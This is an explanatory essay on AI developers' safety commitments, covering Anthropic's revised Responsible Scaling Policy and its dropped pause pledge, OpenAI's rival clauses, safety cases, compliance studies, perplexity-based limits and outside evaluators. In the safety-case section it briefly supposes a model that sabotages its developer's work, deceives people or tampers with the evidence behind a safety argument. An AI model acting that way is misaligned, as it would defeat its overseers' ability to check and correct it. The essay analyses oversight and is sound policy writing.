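In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the product as High in biology and added the safeguards for that level. Its first statement about Astra and the Critical cyber threshold, in August 2026, followed the same reasoning.

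The 2025 decisions are easy to defend. Anthropic reports that it could apply ASL-3 without undue burden, and the harm at stake was a biological attack. Even a small chance of preventing one would justify a filter that sometimes blocks a biology student's questions.

Anthropic had good reason to act when it could not rule out a danger, but this practice made it harder to persuade others, for whom the same uncertainty was a weak reason to act. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and other companies. Instead, it describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. It supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models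 were available by the time the trial ended.

### What a safety case adds

A designation specifies which safeguards apply but not why they are sufficient. A laboratory can try to explain why with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Suppose the laboratory that found the flaw in the image library wants to give 50 security teams access to its model. Its case might rest on these claims:

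| Claim | Evidence | What would show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The teams are who they say they are | Identity checks and references | An account in the hands of someone else |
| Monitoring will catch a team that attacks other people's systems | Staff secretly stage 300 such attacks, and the monitors catch them all | A missed attack |
| Thieves cannot take the weights | A break-in attempt by an outside firm, which fails | A successful break-in, or an unexplained transfer of data |

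If the laboratory is 95 per cent sure of each of three claims, and its doubts about them are independent, it is only 86 per cent sure that all three are true. Critics can challenge the weakest claim. The laboratory also knows in advance which events should make it close the accounts.

Anthropic moved towards this approach in February 2026. It had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models, so it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make at each level of ability. For example, once a model has enough access and skill to sabotage its developer's work, the developer should have a strong argument that it will not do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At first, the argument can rest on what the model cannot do. Later it needs evidence from monitoring, restrictions on access, code review and tests of whether the model tends to deceive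 people. If models do much of the research behind the argument, analysts also have to ask whether the models have tampered with the evidence.

Almost any developer can write an argument that it finds convincing. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. METR tried out part of that role in 2025, when it reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic. It received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Reviewers are more useful when they try to refute the argument than when they check that every section is present. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on how to attack each other's safety cases before anyone first uses the models.

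### How Anthropic changed its promise

The best-known promise in the field was Anthropic's promise to pause. Its wording changed as follows:

| Version | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind |
| 2.2, May 2025 | If a model in training needs better security than the company has, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" |
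| 3.0, February 2026 | Of its recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The company "would strongly consider pausing" even where it has made no commitment to do so |

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, which quotes the 2023 sentence, slightly overstates the change when it reports that the commitment is gone. Version 3.0 keeps a promise to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good.

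Neither situation looks likely. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on the AI Security Institute's tests within weeks, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence of a long lead. Strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards would be even harder to get. Anthropic has not promised to delay in the ordinary case, where rivals are close behind and nobody outside those companies knows how careful they are.

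The earlier promise also had an exception. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Under that version, Anthropic had to pause unless it could identify a reckless rival, whereas the new version lets it continue unless it has good evidence that it has a clear lead or that its rivals are careful. Because the evidence is usually poor, the change usually replaces a pause with a judgement by the company.

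Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous test results had weakened the public case for caution, American politics had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need were more than one company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and judged it "currently not possible". In the earlier arithmetic, the burden of the precaution had risen from 1 to more than the company could bear.

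The main argument was that if Anthropic paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

### Did Anthropic break its word?

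Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks it did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to pause. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that withdrawing it makes it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic or for laboratories and governments to coordinate. He adds that abandoning a promise harms a company even if the promise was a mistake. In a second article, he describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental principle.

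Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Readers of the essay disputed this on the forum LessWrong. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier explanation of such commitments, in which companies would delay development "if needed" until the safeguards were ready. The commenter thought it would be odd to read that as "unless other groups are not also delaying". But the same explanation also included a warning that responsible companies might keep such commitments while others ignored them.

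Karnofsky is right about the footnote, but the critics have the better argument about how most people understood the promise. Anthropic put the pledge in the opening sentence of its 2025 policy and the exception in a footnote on page 13. Researchers who study these policies for a living also read it as a pledge. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says simply that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

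Still, announcing a change in advance is much better than secretly ignoring the old rule. Some benefits of the original promise also remain after the change, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept their frameworks and California wrote the idea into law. The damage to Anthropic's credibility is harder to measure, but the next time it promises to do something difficult, people will reasonably ask what would make it change its mind.

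By July 2026 Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times in less than five months. Some revisions strengthened outside checks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now request external reviews and must approve the reviewers. Other revisions, in April and July, adjusted the threshold for automated AI research. Under the current policy, a model has not crossed that threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without the help of AI.

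Anthropic had a reason to redefine the threshold, since a steady trend gives less cause to expect a sudden acceleration. But it did so while its models were getting closer to that threshold. Outsiders can see every change in a public log, but they may get no advance notice, because the 2026 policy allows Anthropic to publish a revision on the day it takes effect. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic had promised to publish revisions before they took effect.

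### When a rival goes ahead

OpenAI has a similar escape clause. In the version of its Preparedness Framework from April 2025, it said it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. The two companies' rules compare as follows:

| Policy | When the company may do less | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government to regulate |
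| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has gone ahead without comparable safeguards | Announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | At any time, as far as the industry-wide recommendations go | Carry out its own safety plan, and explain the remaining risks in a report every three to six months |

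OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the three. It requires a public announcement and confirmation, so a rumour about a Chinese model would not be enough. Its weakness is that it measures OpenAI's safeguards against a rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless competitor's rate 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. The requirement not to raise overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement, and a series of small increases can each pass.

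### How well companies have kept their promises

In 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks during training and to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's December 2025 list has only twelve frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not kept their promise to publish one. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

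These figures cover only what companies wrote down. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on whether they had publicly shown that they kept eight promises to the US government. It divided the promises into specific practices and gave points for each one that a company had shown it followed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

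A zero in that study means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company may have excellent security and say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves, so the scores probably understate compliance, especially for security. But nobody could rely on a promise without being able to see whether it was kept. The study's main recommendation is that companies disclose how they are meeting their commitments in a form that others can verify.

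Neither count covers pledges to pause, which matter most and are the hardest to test. A company can keep such a pledge for years just because nothing has triggered it.

### One number for the whole industry

If companies break promises because of their rivals, they could make their promises together. They would need to agree on a measurement that everyone can use to tell when the promises apply. OpenAI suggested one in Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026.

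Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Suppose it gives the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these numbers, without their minus signs, are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average, 1.07, is the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, so lower is better.

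OpenAI computes its figures on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. Developers measure a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained further for use in a product. The third column below converts each score into the typical (geometric average) probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
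|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | New abilities that he cannot predict |

Pachocki argues that surprising abilities appear as perplexity falls, and that nobody knows beforehand which ones. Ordinary tests become useless once models score full marks, whereas researchers have tracked perplexity for years. It also means the same thing whether people or AI systems did the research. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of improvements in the first stage of training as soon as 2027, faster than people could learn to monitor the results.

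He therefore proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would stay within it until they reached a specific goal in understanding and monitoring their models, and then set the next limit. His example of a goal is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS notes that he did not specify the first limit or a date.

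Publishing the figures put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because competitors now know more about its progress. Several people outside the company welcomed the disclosure. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. One of her colleagues prefers a limit based on perplexity to one on computing power, because much recent progress comes from using the same computing power more efficiently.

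Pachocki admits that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses improvements made after the first stage of training, such as teaching a model to reason at length. And since no model can predict text perfectly, the score will approach an unknown floor. As it does, smaller drops may reflect larger gains in ability.

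The most serious problem for a limit is that the measure does not capture later training. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have done little to restrain the progress in between. A binding limit might even encourage companies to leave the base model alone and put all their effort into the later stages of training. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover those stages, and he has not said what the measurements are.

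Critics also question what the number means. The forecaster Eliezer Yudkowsky says nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki agrees. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly a product of how the measurements were made. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says perplexity may have fallen and mathematical performance improved at the same time without one causing the other. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind warn that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

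The problem of comparison looks easier to solve. Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose one company splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens and scores 1.0. Both total 200, so they predict the passage equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing by bytes instead of tokens, which gives both companies the same score. Microsoft has reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same data and both companies split text the same way.

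Companies would also need a shared set of test texts that none of them had trained on, and someone outside the companies to keep it.

Anthropic has not published a score. It sold shares to the public this autumn, and Mowshowitz explains that securities law makes it risky for the company to release a score before 14 December. Rules against false statements to investors can therefore also delay accurate safety disclosures.

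### Who would check

A company can report a false score or fail to disclose that it has reached a limit. In September Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Amodei reports that the work has begun. These evaluators could confirm a perplexity score or notice that a paused training run had restarted, without publishing anything useful to a competitor.

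The same month, six companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. It is voluntary and carries no penalty, but journalists can still use it as a list of things to ask for, such as the name of each company's auditor.

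Amodei has since called for legislation that would include embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves itself and rules on the general pace of development. Anthropic has not promised to slow down alone, and says in its prospectus that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company will host the evaluators but considers the other measures worthwhile only if the whole industry takes part. That position is consistent with the February policy, and telling investors about it is more honest than making a promise the company does not expect to keep.

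An evaluator can see a problem but usually cannot stop a release. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) tells investors to look at who has the authority to pause a release, and whether they would keep that authority if the company missed a revenue target. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

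### A promise that outsiders can check

A typical vague promise is "We will not widely release a model with dangerous cyber capabilities until appropriate safeguards are in place." The laboratory decides what "widely", "dangerous" and "appropriate" mean, so it can hardly break the promise. It could make the same promise in terms that outsiders can check.

| Part | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The model builds working attacks on at least 5 of 20 recent flaws in a private test, or the testers cannot rule out that it could |
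| Action | Only vetted security teams may use the model, and the laboratory does not publish the weights |
| Evidence needed to widen access | An outside team makes 300 varied attempts to get forbidden help, and none succeeds. A second team then spends 500 hours looking for a way through and finds none that works broadly |
| Judge | An evaluator named before testing starts, whom the laboratory cannot dismiss during the review and who publishes its own conclusion |
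| Deadline | The laboratory announces the trigger within 14 days, and the evaluator reports on the restrictions every 60 days |
| Revision | The laboratory gives 90 days' notice and its reasons. A change never applies to a model that has already met the trigger |

The trigger includes "cannot rule out" because a model might do badly on the test for reasons unrelated to its ability. The second team is there because real attackers search for weaknesses, and random attempts do not imitate that search.

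The laboratory would have to publish every round of testing. A model whose safeguards fail 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure. If the laboratory could quietly repeat the test ten times with fresh requests, the chance of passing at least once would rise to about 40 per cent. Publishing a hash of the plan before each round would let outsiders count the rounds. Even a model with good safeguards, which fail only 0.1 per cent of the time, would have a 26 per cent chance of failing a round, so the laboratory should expect some unnecessary delays.

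The test of 20 flaws will go out of date, and a 90-day notice period would be too slow if the trigger turned out to be badly wrong. The evaluator could have the power to tighten the rule immediately, but any loosening would still require the full 90 days' notice, because an unnecessary restriction is easier to undo than a release.

The rule also needs a clause about rivals, or the laboratory will invent one under pressure. The clause could allow wider hosted access if another developer has published the weights of a model that the evaluator has tested and found equally capable. A competitor's announcement would not be enough. The laboratory would have to say publicly that it was using the exception. The exception would not let it release its own weights, because it could not recall them even if a rival had already released similar ones.
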